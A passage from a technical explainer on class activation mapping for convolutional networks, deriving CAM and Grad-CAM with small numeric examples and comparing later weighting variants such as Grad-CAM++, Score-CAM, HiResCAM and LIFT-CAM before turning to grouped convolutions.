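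Take two 2 × 2 feature maps with weights of 1 and −0.5:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad M_c=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network first averages each feature map, which gives 1 and 0.5, and then takes the weighted sum of these means to get the class score, 1 · 1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. Averaging the class activation map gives the same score, (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. The top-left position contributes 1 to the score and the bottom-right contributes −0.25.

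Each class has its own weights, so the same feature maps give a different heatmap for each class. In the bar-and-step network, every row is 1 0 0 in one pooled map and 0 0 1 in the other. With weights of 3 and 3, every row of the map for "bar" is 3 0 3. With weights of 6 and −6, every row of the map for "step" is 6 0 −6. The right-hand edge therefore counts for "bar" and against "step". The gradient heatmaps did not show this because they had lost their signs. A feature map after a ReLU is never negative and measures how strongly a pattern is present, so the sign in a class activation map shows whether the pattern counts for or against the class.

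Zhou and colleagues found that, in one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

### Fitting a network to the method

AlexNet and VGG end in several dense layers, so they have no single weight between a channel and a class. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a linear layer, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They also removed some later layers from GoogLeNet, which already ended in global average pooling, to enlarge its last maps from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14.

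The changes made the networks less accurate. The share of validation images with a wrong top prediction rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. It rose most for AlexNet, from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. A heatmap from one of these networks also explains the altered network rather than the original.

With global max-pooling, each channel's contribution to the score comes only from the position of its maximum. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling also leads to better training for class activation mapping. Low values anywhere reduce the mean, so training encourages the network to respond to every distinctive part of an object, while under max-pooling one part is enough.

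### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, gets its weights from the gradient and needs no change to the network. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Run the image forward, then run the gradient of the class score $y^c$ (before softmax) back to the chosen convolutional layer.
2. Average the gradient over all positions of each feature map, which gives one weight per channel:

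$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and replace negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

4. Scale the result to the range from 0 to 1 and stretch it to the size of the image.

For a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, this gives the class activation map again, without its negative part. The proof takes one derivative. Raising $A^k_{ij}$ by a small amount raises the channel's mean by 1/*Z* of that amount, so

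$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

at every position. The average of a constant is the constant itself, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$, and therefore

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{ReLU}(M_c).$$

Scaling the map to its own maximum removes the factor 1/*Z*. In the 2 × 2 example, *Z* is 4 and the gradients are 0.25 everywhere in the first map and −0.125 everywhere in the second. The weighted sum is 0.25 · 4 = 1 at the top left and −0.125 · 2 = −0.25 at the bottom right. After the ReLU, only the 1 remains, so the Grad-CAM map equals the rectified class activation map divided by 4.

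The gradient exists for any differentiable output, so the method also works on networks that do more than classify. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs. When the question was the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

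### What the ReLU and the scaling remove

The ReLU sets to zero every position where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. In the 2 × 2 example, the finished heatmap has one bright cell and doesn't show that the bottom-right corner lowered the score by a quarter of a point. Because the ReLU comes after the sum over channels, opposing contributions at the same position can also cancel out, so a cell with contributions of 5 and −5 looks the same as an empty one.

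Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted a map of the features that favour a class, and they expected negative positions to belong to other objects in the picture. In a test that drew a box around the highlighted region, leaving out the ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%, which supports using it to find objects. However, a user who wants to understand a decision may need the negative part. *Grad-CAM* describes how to show it by reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the procedure. In the example, this leaves 0.25 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere.

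Scaling each Grad-CAM map to its own maximum removes information about how strong the evidence for a class is. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The maps for the two animals still highlighted the right places. They count this as robustness, and it does suggest that the features for cats and dogs survived in the last layer. But it also means that a class with a probability near zero can have a map as bright and tidy as the top class's, so readers need to see the class score alongside the map.

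### Which layer to use

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, but the last one is the usual choice. Channels in later layers respond to patterns more closely tied to a class, such as a face or a wheel, and the dense layers after the last convolutional layer do not keep the spatial grid. The resulting map is coarse. For a 224 × 224 image, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical map sizes of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells in deep layers and 56 × 56 in shallow ones. Shallow maps are sharper, but they are often noisy and distinguish less well between classes.

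Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps became less accurate in the earlier layers of a 200-layer ResNet. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps were correct throughout the last set of blocks, which share one grid size. In layers before the network shrinks its maps to that size, Grad-CAM no longer found the right animal.

Apart from noise, Grad-CAM has a problem in early layers because it gives each channel a single weight, which assumes that the channel matters equally everywhere in the image. That is reasonable for a channel that responds to dog faces. But an early channel for vertical edges may respond to the dog, the cat and the door frame, while the gradient for "dog" may be large at the dog and near zero at the cat and the door frame. Averaging merges these values into one weight, so the map shows all the vertical edges. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues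 (2026) explain in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, using linear algebra, that the average keeps only the part of the gradient that is uniform over the map. In a layer that feeds global average pooling directly, such as the last block of a ResNet, the gradient is already uniform, so averaging loses nothing.

As a rule of thumb, the last layer is too coarse for an object that covers fewer than about four cells of its map. An object that covers a fraction ρ of the image covers about ρ*HW* cells of an *H* × *W* map. After the usual interpolation, the brightest point of the heatmap lies at the centre of a cell. An object narrower than a cell can fall between two centres, and then no choice of weights can put the peak on it. An object two cells wide and two cells high always contains a centre, which is why the limit is about four cells. On a 7 × 7 map, that is 8% of the image, or a square of 64 × 64 pixels in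 a 224-pixel photograph. On a 14 × 14 map, it is 2%.

The argument is geometric and treats objects as rectangles, but the measurements are consistent with it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined the last layer with a finer one and counted how often the peak fell on the object. Adding the finer layer raised that rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

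### What upsampling adds

To lay the map over the photograph, the software has to stretch it, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with a weighted average of the nearest cells. The top row of the rectified 2 × 2 map is 1 0. Stretched to eight pixels, it becomes

$$1 \quad 1 \quad 0.875 \quad 0.625 \quad 0.375 \quad 0.125 \quad 0 \quad 0.$$

The fifth and sixth pixels receive some heat even though they belong to the right-hand cell, which contributed nothing. The slope suggests that importance fades gradually towards the right, but the network produced only two numbers. In a colour overlay, the same slope appears as a red centre with yellow and blue rings. These rings come from the interpolation and the colour scale, and do not outline anything the network detected.

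Stretching the map is still sensible, because convolution and pooling keep the layout of the image, so a cell at the top left of the map responds to the top left of the photograph. But bilinear interpolation ignores the size of the area each cell responds to. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each cell's value over the pixels in a bell shape that matches the cell's effective receptive field. The aim is to show the area behind each cell's value, not to make the map sharper.

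### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether it lies in the stripes or the ears. Guided backpropagation shows stripes and ears, but its pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are indistinguishable for the photograph of a cat and a dog. Selvaraju and colleagues combine the two methods in *Grad-CAM* as Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided-backpropagation picture for the same class.

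Suppose the eight pixels above have equally sharp edges at the second and seventh pixels, and guided backpropagation gives 0.8 at both and zero elsewhere. The stretched Grad-CAM map has 1 at the second pixel and 0 at the seventh, so multiplying the two maps keeps the first edge and removes the second. Grad-CAM selects the region, and guided backpropagation adds the detail inside it. For "tiger cat", the combined map shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried DeconvNet in place of guided backpropagation and got similar results with more artefacts.

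The product has the weaknesses of both factors. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments suggest that much of the detail in a backward picture comes from the photograph rather than the chosen unit, and multiplying by a smooth map can't change that. If the stripes stand out, then according to Grad-CAM the cat region mattered to the score, and the photograph has stripes there. The product doesn't show whether the network used the stripes to recognise the cat, which is easy to forget because the picture is so sharp.

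### Compared with pixel-level methods

| | Does the map change with the class? | Finest detail | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Hardly, in practice | One pixel | One forward, one backward |
| Occlusion | Yes | The size of the square | Several hundred forward |
| CAM | Yes | One cell | One forward |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | One cell | One forward, part of one backward |
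| Guided Grad-CAM | Yes, through the Grad-CAM factor | One pixel, within a coarse region | One forward, one guided backward, part of an ordinary backward |

Class activation maps discriminate between classes because they stop at the last feature maps, which each class weights differently. Below that layer, all classes share the same filters and ReLU masks. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, add that gradients at the pixels look like white noise, which in practice obscures the differences between classes.

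Stopping early lowers the map's resolution. A 14 × 14 map has 196 values, while a saliency map of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176.

CAM and Grad-CAM both need less computation than occlusion. If the network has the architecture CAM requires, CAM needs only the forward pass that produced the prediction, because the weights it uses are stored in the last layer. Grad-CAM adds a backward pass, which stops at the chosen layer and so skips most of the network. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients repeat the full backward pass dozens or hundreds of times.

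### When the map is a true decomposition

When a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the class activation map at the last convolutional layer shows exactly how much each position contributes to the score, and its values average to the score minus the bias. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have this form, as Draelos and Carin point out, so users can compute the exact map for these networks without retraining. Most software then applies a ReLU and rescales the map, so the heatmap it displays is no longer exact. In the 2 × 2 example, the Grad-CAM values add up to 0.75 before the ReLU and 1 after it.

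Even the exact map decomposes the score into values of the last feature maps rather than pixels, and it does not show how the network computed those values.

The map also decomposes the score and not the probability. Suppose someone adds 1 to the second channel's weight for every class in the 2 × 2 example. Every score rises by 0.5, the mean of that channel, and softmax gives the same probabilities as before. But the weight for the class in question has gone from −0.5 to 0.5, and its map is now

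$$M_c=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map now shows evidence against the class as evidence for it, although the network's predictions are unchanged for every image. The difference between two classes' maps avoids this problem because the added amount cancels. For "bar" minus "step", every row of the difference is −3 0 9. The mean is 2, which is the gap between the scores, and the largest value is at the right-hand edge, which distinguishes a bar from a step. The map for "bar" alone gave both edges the same value.

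Grad-CAM loses its exactness in a network that feeds its last feature maps into one dense layer without pooling them first. Each position then has its own weight. Take a single channel *A* with the weights *W*:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is 4 − 2 = 2. Multiplying each value by its own gradient, which here is its weight, gives 4 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right. These products add up exactly to the score, and Draelos and Carin call this method HiResCAM. Grad-CAM instead multiplies each value by the average of the four weights, 0.5, which gives 2 and 1 at the same positions. It therefore marks the bottom-right position as evidence for the class, although that position lowers the score, and its values add up to 3 instead of 2.

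For every other case, including networks with several dense layers, such as the original VGG, and maps from earlier layers, Draelos and Carin find no such guarantee for either method. The gradient describes the rest of the network only near the current activations. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, accordingly treat Grad-CAM as a first-order approximation, which compares the feature maps with a baseline of all zeros:

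$$y^c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Grad-CAM introduces one error by replacing a channel's gradients with their average, and another by treating a curved function as a straight line down to zero activation.

The second error can cause Grad-CAM to give a channel no weight even if the score depends on it. This happens when the channel is saturated, like the input in the Integrated Gradients example, because its gradient is then zero. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later methods that keep the weighted sum of feature maps but obtain the weights by changing the input or the channels and measuring the effect on the score.

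## Other ways to weight the feature maps

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for Grad-CAM's averaged gradients. Most keep the weighted sum,

$$L^c = h\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right),$$

where *h* is usually a ReLU, and change only the weight $\alpha_k^c$ that each channel receives. The review by Eshghi and colleagues covers 57 papers since 2016 that introduce, refine or analyse such methods. Its largest groups include methods that find the weights without gradients and methods that aim for a sharper map. Each variant repairs a particular fault of Grad-CAM, and the repairs differ greatly in cost.

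### Reweighted gradients

Grad-CAM often marks only one of several dogs in a photograph, or only part of a snake. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an invented example of three feature maps that respond to different parts of an object. Each map has 80 positions. The first is 1 at 15 of them, the second at 4 and the third at 2, and all other values are 0. If the gradient is also 1 at the active positions and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part appears 7.5 times fainter than the largest. Averaging the gradient over only the positions where it is positive gives all three maps a weight of 1.

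The full method, Grad-CAM++, gives every position its own coefficient and drops negative gradients. Writing *g* for the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$, the weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{g_{ij}^2}{2g_{ij}^2 + g_{ij}^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\;\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial e^{S_c}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

The fraction comes from second and third derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero for the score, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the exponential of the score instead. Its higher derivatives can be computed from powers of the score's first derivative, so one backward pass is enough, as for Grad-CAM. On photographs with hand-drawn boxes, the overlap between the box and the highlighted area rose from 0.28 with Grad-CAM to 0.38 at one brightness threshold, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 when they counted every nonzero pixel. Much of the gain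 therefore comes from brightening parts that Grad-CAM had already marked faintly.

The argument about object size depends on the gradient being zero wherever the map is zero. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position, so a small active area does not reduce the weight. With this constant gradient, the Grad-CAM++ formula gives a channel with classifier weight *w* and mean activation *m* a weight proportional to *w*/(2 + *wm*) if *w* is positive, and zero if *w* is negative. This reduces the relative weight of the channels that contribute most to the class score and removes those that count against the class. Unlike Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ therefore does not reproduce the class activation map in these networks.

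XGrad-CAM, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses a different fault. Grad-CAM's values need not add up to the class score. XGrad-CAM averages the gradients in proportion to the activations. In the form that *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives, the weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

In the earlier example of a single channel feeding a dense layer, the activations were 4 and 2, their gradients 1 and −1, and the score 2. Grad-CAM's values added up to 3. XGrad-CAM's weight is 4/6 · 1 − 2/6 · 1 = 1/3, so its values are 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to the score of 2. However, the map still marks the second position as evidence for the class, even though that position lowers the score.

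Fu and colleagues derived the XGrad-CAM rule from two axioms that *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) also applies to class activation maps. The axioms are completeness, which Integrated Gradients also satisfies, and sensitivity, which requires a nonzero attribution for any input whose change alters the output. XGrad-CAM needs no more computation than Grad-CAM, but Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, note that its derivation covers only ReLU networks.

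### Weights from forward passes

Reweighting doesn't help when the gradient is uninformative, as it is for a saturated channel. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also reports channels whose large gradient weights did not match their effect on the class score. For one photograph, Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When the network received only the region where each channel was active, the channel with the largest weight raised the class score least.

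Their method, Score-CAM, uses such masked images to find the weights:

1. Run the image forward and record the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Stretch each map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each stretched map, run the result through the network and record the class score.
4. Subtract the score of a baseline image, usually black, and put the differences for all channels through a softmax to get the weights.
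5. Add up the feature maps with these weights and apply a ReLU.

If three channels change the score by 3, 1 and −1, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A channel that lowers the score still adds a little to the heatmap, and the final ReLU has nothing to remove, because the feature maps and the weights are all positive. The baseline also makes no difference, since the softmax cancels any amount subtracted from every score. Wang and colleagues report that the softmax matters for telling classes apart. Without it, their map for "tiger cat" covered both the cat and the dog.

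The mask shows the network everything in the region, not only the pattern the channel responds to. If a channel responds to a dog's collar, its mask also lets through the fur around the collar, and its weight includes the effect of the fur. The rescaling in step 2 also gives a channel that barely responds as strong a mask as a very active one. So Score-CAM's weight describes a region of the image more than a channel.

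Score-CAM places more of its heat on objects than Grad-CAM does. Wang and colleagues measured the share of each map's heat that fell inside the object's bounding box and found 63.7% for Score-CAM and 48.1% for Grad-CAM. Jung and Oh repeated the measurement with the same kind of network and got 51.1% and 47.8%. Wang and colleagues had left out images in which the object covered more than half the picture, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the smaller gap is a reason for caution about Score-CAM's advantage.

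Ablation-CAM instead removes one channel at a time inside the network. Its weight is the relative drop in the score when all of a channel's values become zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(-k)}}{S_c}.$$

In the two-channel example with weights of 1 and −0.5, the score is 0.75. Removing the first channel lowers it to −0.25, and removing the second raises it to 1, so the weights are 4/3 and −1/3. Unlike Score-CAM, the method keeps evidence against the class. It also handles the saturated input from the Integrated Gradients example, where the gradient is zero but removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

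Ablation-CAM fails, however, when channels are redundant. If the score is min(1, *a* + *b*) and both channels have the value 1, removing either one leaves the score at 1. Ablation-CAM therefore gives both a weight of zero, although the score depends entirely on the two together. The gradient is also zero in this case.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM both need one forward pass per channel, or 512 passes for the last layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. Score-CAM has to run the whole network each time. Ablation-CAM changes nothing before the chosen layer, so it only has to rerun the later layers. This may be why *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) calls Ablation-CAM fast, while Jung and Oh say it takes a lot of computation. Group-CAM, Cluster-CAM and Ablation-CAM++ reduce the number of passes by treating similar maps as one.

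Recipro-CAM needs less computation than Score-CAM because it works with positions instead of channels. It keeps the feature values at one position, sets those at all other positions to zero and uses the resulting class score as the heatmap value there. A 7 × 7 map takes 49 partial passes, however many channels the layer has. According to Eshghi and colleagues, its developers measured it at 148 times the speed of Score-CAM.

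Pham (2023) points out in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* that forward-only methods can also be used with software for running trained networks, such as ONNX and OpenVINO, which may not provide gradients.

### A map without a class

*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) weights the feature maps using their first principal component, the combination of channels that accounts for the most variation in their values. In the simplest version, this component is computed from a table with one row for each position in the image and one column for each channel. It gives one weight per channel, and the weighted sum of the maps is the heatmap. The method uses neither gradients nor class scores.

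The two-channel example has a 4 at the top left of the first channel and a 2 at the bottom right of the second. If the values aren't centred, the main component lies along the first channel, so the weights are 1 and 0 and only the top left is highlighted. Eigen-CAM produces this same map for every class, including one for which the first channel is evidence against. The 2025 paper on PCA and SVM layers notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

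Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence as a strength, because the map stays on the object even when the dense layers misclassify it. This helps a user who wants to find the main object with little computation. It is a serious defect for someone who wants to know why the network made the mistake, because changing the dense layers would change the prediction but not the map.

### A weight for every position

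All the channel weights above share a limitation, which one channel is enough to show. Let its feature map *A* feed a dense layer with the weights *W*:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is 3 · 2 = 6, and all of it comes from the top-left cell. The dense layer ignores the bottom-left cell, whatever its value. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get 0.5 and multiplies the map by it:

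$$0.5\,A=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\1.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both active cells are equally bright. No other channel weight would help, because any positive weight gives the same picture once the software scales the map to its maximum. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes this fault as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that a part that never affects the output receive no credit. Grad-CAM can violate this axiom whenever the gradient varies from place to place.

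HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed for this reason, skips the averaging:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\right),\qquad W\odot A=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symbol ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication. The method takes the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM, and the map now marks only the cell that produced the score.

Draelos and Carin describe a network for chest CT scans where a reader would draw different conclusions depending on the method used. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM suggested that the network had relied on the body wall and the heart.

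On everyday photographs, they compared the two methods with variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They had removed the global average pooling, since the two methods would otherwise have produced identical maps at the last layer. Crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects, at 31.8% compared with 29.1% for the ResNet. Averaging spreads heat over more of the object, so the less exact map got the better overlap score. (They also report that HiResCAM is at a distance of exactly zero from the locations the model used, but they define those locations by the same product, so the result could not have been otherwise.)

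LayerCAM, from 2021, differs from HiResCAM only in setting negative gradients to zero before the multiplication:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\right)\odot A^k\right).$$

LayerCAM is meant to produce usable maps from earlier, finer layers, where a single weight per channel works badly. Qiu, Jin and Zhang tested this on VGG-16 in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) by keeping the half of the pixels that each map ranked highest and blurring the rest. With maps taken after the fourth pooling layer, the class probability fell by an average of 45% for Grad-CAM and 24% for LayerCAM. After the second pooling layer, the falls were 84% and 31%. Score-CAM's fall also grew, from 33% to 57%, because it too gives each channel only one weight.

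LayerCAM still gets noisier in early layers because the gradients do. FG-CAM, by Qiu and colleagues, weights the maps only at the last layer, then passes the result back to finer layers using the rules of relevance propagation. Its score in the same test hardly changed with depth (19% and 20%).

Dropping negative gradients can hide evidence against a class. If two feature maps contribute 5 and −5 at the same location, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM show nothing there, while LayerCAM shows 5. This may be useful for finding objects, but Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, criticises the confusion of object localisation with explanation in both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++.

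### Weights from game theory

Most of these rules rest on intuition about what a good weight would be. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a more principled way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Treating the channels as players, we add them back one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and average over all possible orders. In the redundant example, whichever channel comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives ½. Ablation-CAM gave both zero because it measures only the change each channel makes when it is added last.

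The exact calculation requires the score for every subset of channels, and 512 channels have 2⁵¹² subsets. Jung and Oh approximate it in a single backward pass with DeepLIFT. This method replaces the gradient of each nonlinear step with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from a reference point. Their LIFT-CAM uses zero activations as the reference and adds up the contributions within each channel. In the redundant example, the sum goes from 0 to 2 and the score from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and each channel again gets ½. If all the layers after the chosen one are linear, as in a ResNet, LIFT-CAM's weights are the exact Shapley values.

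To check the approximation on VGG-16, Jung and Oh estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders and measured how similar each method's weights were to them. A similarity of 1 means that the weights are proportional to the Shapley values. Jung and Oh also measured the share of heat inside the object's box. All the figures are for ImageNet photographs.

| | Similarity to Shapley values | Heat inside the box | Extra work per image |
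|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 47.8% | Part of a backward pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 49.1% | Part of a backward pass |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 47.9% | Part of a backward pass |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 51.1% | 512 forward passes |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 51.9% | 512 partial forward passes |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 52.4% | Part of a modified backward pass |

LIFT-CAM clearly approximates the Shapley values well, with far less computation than Ablation-CAM, but that doesn't make them the right weights for a heatmap. A Shapley value is a channel's total contribution to the score, which already includes how active the channel is. Multiplying it by the feature map counts that activity twice. In the two-channel example, the contributions are 1 and −0.25, so LIFT-CAM's map has 4 at the top left and −0.5 at the bottom right, while the exact class activation map has 4 and −1. Ablation-CAM gives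 the same 8 to 1 ratio as LIFT-CAM. The weights add up to the score as they should, but the values in the map don't divide it correctly among positions. By the same reasoning, the exact class activation map would do badly on the table's first measure.

Cai computes Shapley values with positions as the players instead of channels. If a linear approximation replaces the layers after the chosen one, adding a position changes the score by its activations times their gradients, regardless of the order in which positions are added. The Shapley values then equal HiResCAM's values. Grad-CAM differs because it averages the gradients, which Cai partly defends on the grounds that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image.

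ShapleyCAM extends the approximation to second derivatives. Averaging over all orders then gives position *j* the value

$$\phi_j=\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_j}-\tfrac12\,(HA)^k_j\right)A^k_j,$$

where *y* is the output under study and *H* the table of its second derivatives with respect to the activations. Take $y = x^2$ at $x = 2$. The gradient is 4, so the gradient times the value is 8, twice the output. The second derivative is 2, so the correction subtracts ½ · 2 · 2 = 2 from the gradient, and the value becomes 2 · 2 = 4, which is right.

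The correction requires further differentiation to compute the product of the table *H* with the activations, but the full table is not needed. In a ReLU network, the correction has no effect when the output is the plain class score, because that score's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. It matters if the network uses smoother activation functions or if the output is curved, like a softmax probability. Both the plain score and the probability have drawbacks, so Cai proposes a new output called ReST. In tests on 12 networks, Cai found that including second derivatives usually improved the maps.

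### Explaining the difference between two classes

A better weight does not help if the question is wrong. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. For a photograph of a grosbeak, Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map for both species, centred on the blue body. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, argue that this is a correct answer to an unhelpful question, since the blue body does raise both scores. Finer-CAM instead explains the score of class *c* minus a multiple γ of the score of a similar class *d*. Because gradients of sums are sums of gradients, the weight becomes

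$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

With γ = 0 this is Grad-CAM, and a larger γ emphasises the distinguishing details more strongly. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes. In the bar-and-step network, the weights are 3 and 3 for "bar" and 6 and −6 for "step". Finer-CAM's weights for "bar" are 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 and 3 + 3.6 = 6.6, so the right-hand edge stands out and the left-hand edge, which both classes have, disappears.

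Any method for choosing α can use the new target. This adds little computation, since one backward pass gives the gradient of the difference, and Score-CAM already gets the scores of all classes from each masked image. But the user has to choose a sensible reference class, and the map can leave out features that are essential to both classes.

The results are better, though mostly by small amounts. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, the localisation score rose from 0.582 to 0.629 with Grad-CAM and from 0.625 to 0.682 with LayerCAM. On photographs of cars, the score with Grad-CAM rose only from 0.561 to 0.565. Zhang and colleagues also masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the probability of the right class fell than that of the closest competing class. On Birds-525, the difference was 0.192 with the new method and 0.174 with Grad-CAM alone, but this measure tests exactly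 what the method aims for. The ordinary deletion score, which depends only on the right class, did not change for Grad-CAM on either CUB or the cars.

If a channel's weight changes by the same amount for every class, the map stays the same only with full subtraction (γ = 1). The difference between the "bar" and "step" maps was also unaffected by such a change. With γ = 0.6 and a single reference class, 40% of the change remains.

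### Choosing among the variants

Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule guarantees maps that are causally faithful, have high resolution, take little computation and work with any model. Their comparisons also show that newer methods do not reliably beat older ones, and that a method can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of map in *Fusion-CAM*. They describe gradient maps as selective but patchy, and masking maps as covering the whole object but blurring its edges. Where the two maps agree at a pixel, Fusion-CAM keeps a value close to the larger one, and where they differ, it moves towards the average. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.90, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58. The version they tested needs at least as much computation as Score-CAM, which supplies one of the maps. Both maps are sums of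 the same feature maps and can share their errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

In a network with global average pooling followed by one linear layer, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM all reproduce the class activation map at the last convolutional layer, apart from scale and the ReLU. That map already divides the class score exactly among locations. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM generally give a different map, so using them there requires some other purpose, such as covering more of the object. The choice of method matters more in earlier layers and in networks with several dense layers, where no rule is exact. Researchers now also apply the same weighted sum to vision transformers, using the network's representations of image patches in place of convolutional feature maps.

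## Grouped convolutions and grouped feature maps

A class activation map for ResNet-50 adds up 2,048 weighted feature maps, too many to inspect one by one. Grouping channels can make the sum easier to read or quicker to compute, but researchers use "group" for three different things. Grouped convolutions remove connections between channels as part of the network's design. Some training methods push sets of channels to specialise in a class or an object part. Some heatmap methods group a trained network's feature maps to reduce the number of forward passes.

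### Grouped convolution and branches

A grouped convolution splits the input channels and the filters into *g* equal groups, and each filter sees only the input channels of its own group. With $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels and $C_{\text{out}}$ filters that are *k* pixels wide and high, the number of weights is

$$k^2\cdot\frac{C_{\text{in}}}{g}\cdot C_{\text{out}}.$$

An ordinary layer (*g* = 1) from 256 to 256 channels with 3 × 3 filters has 9 · 256 · 256 = 589,824 weights. With 8 groups, each filter spans only 32 channels and the layer has 9 · 32 · 256 = 73,728 weights, an eighth as many, but a pattern in one group's input channels can't affect another group's output in that layer. If several consecutive layers divide the channels into the same groups, the groups form separate branches until an ordinary layer mixes them.

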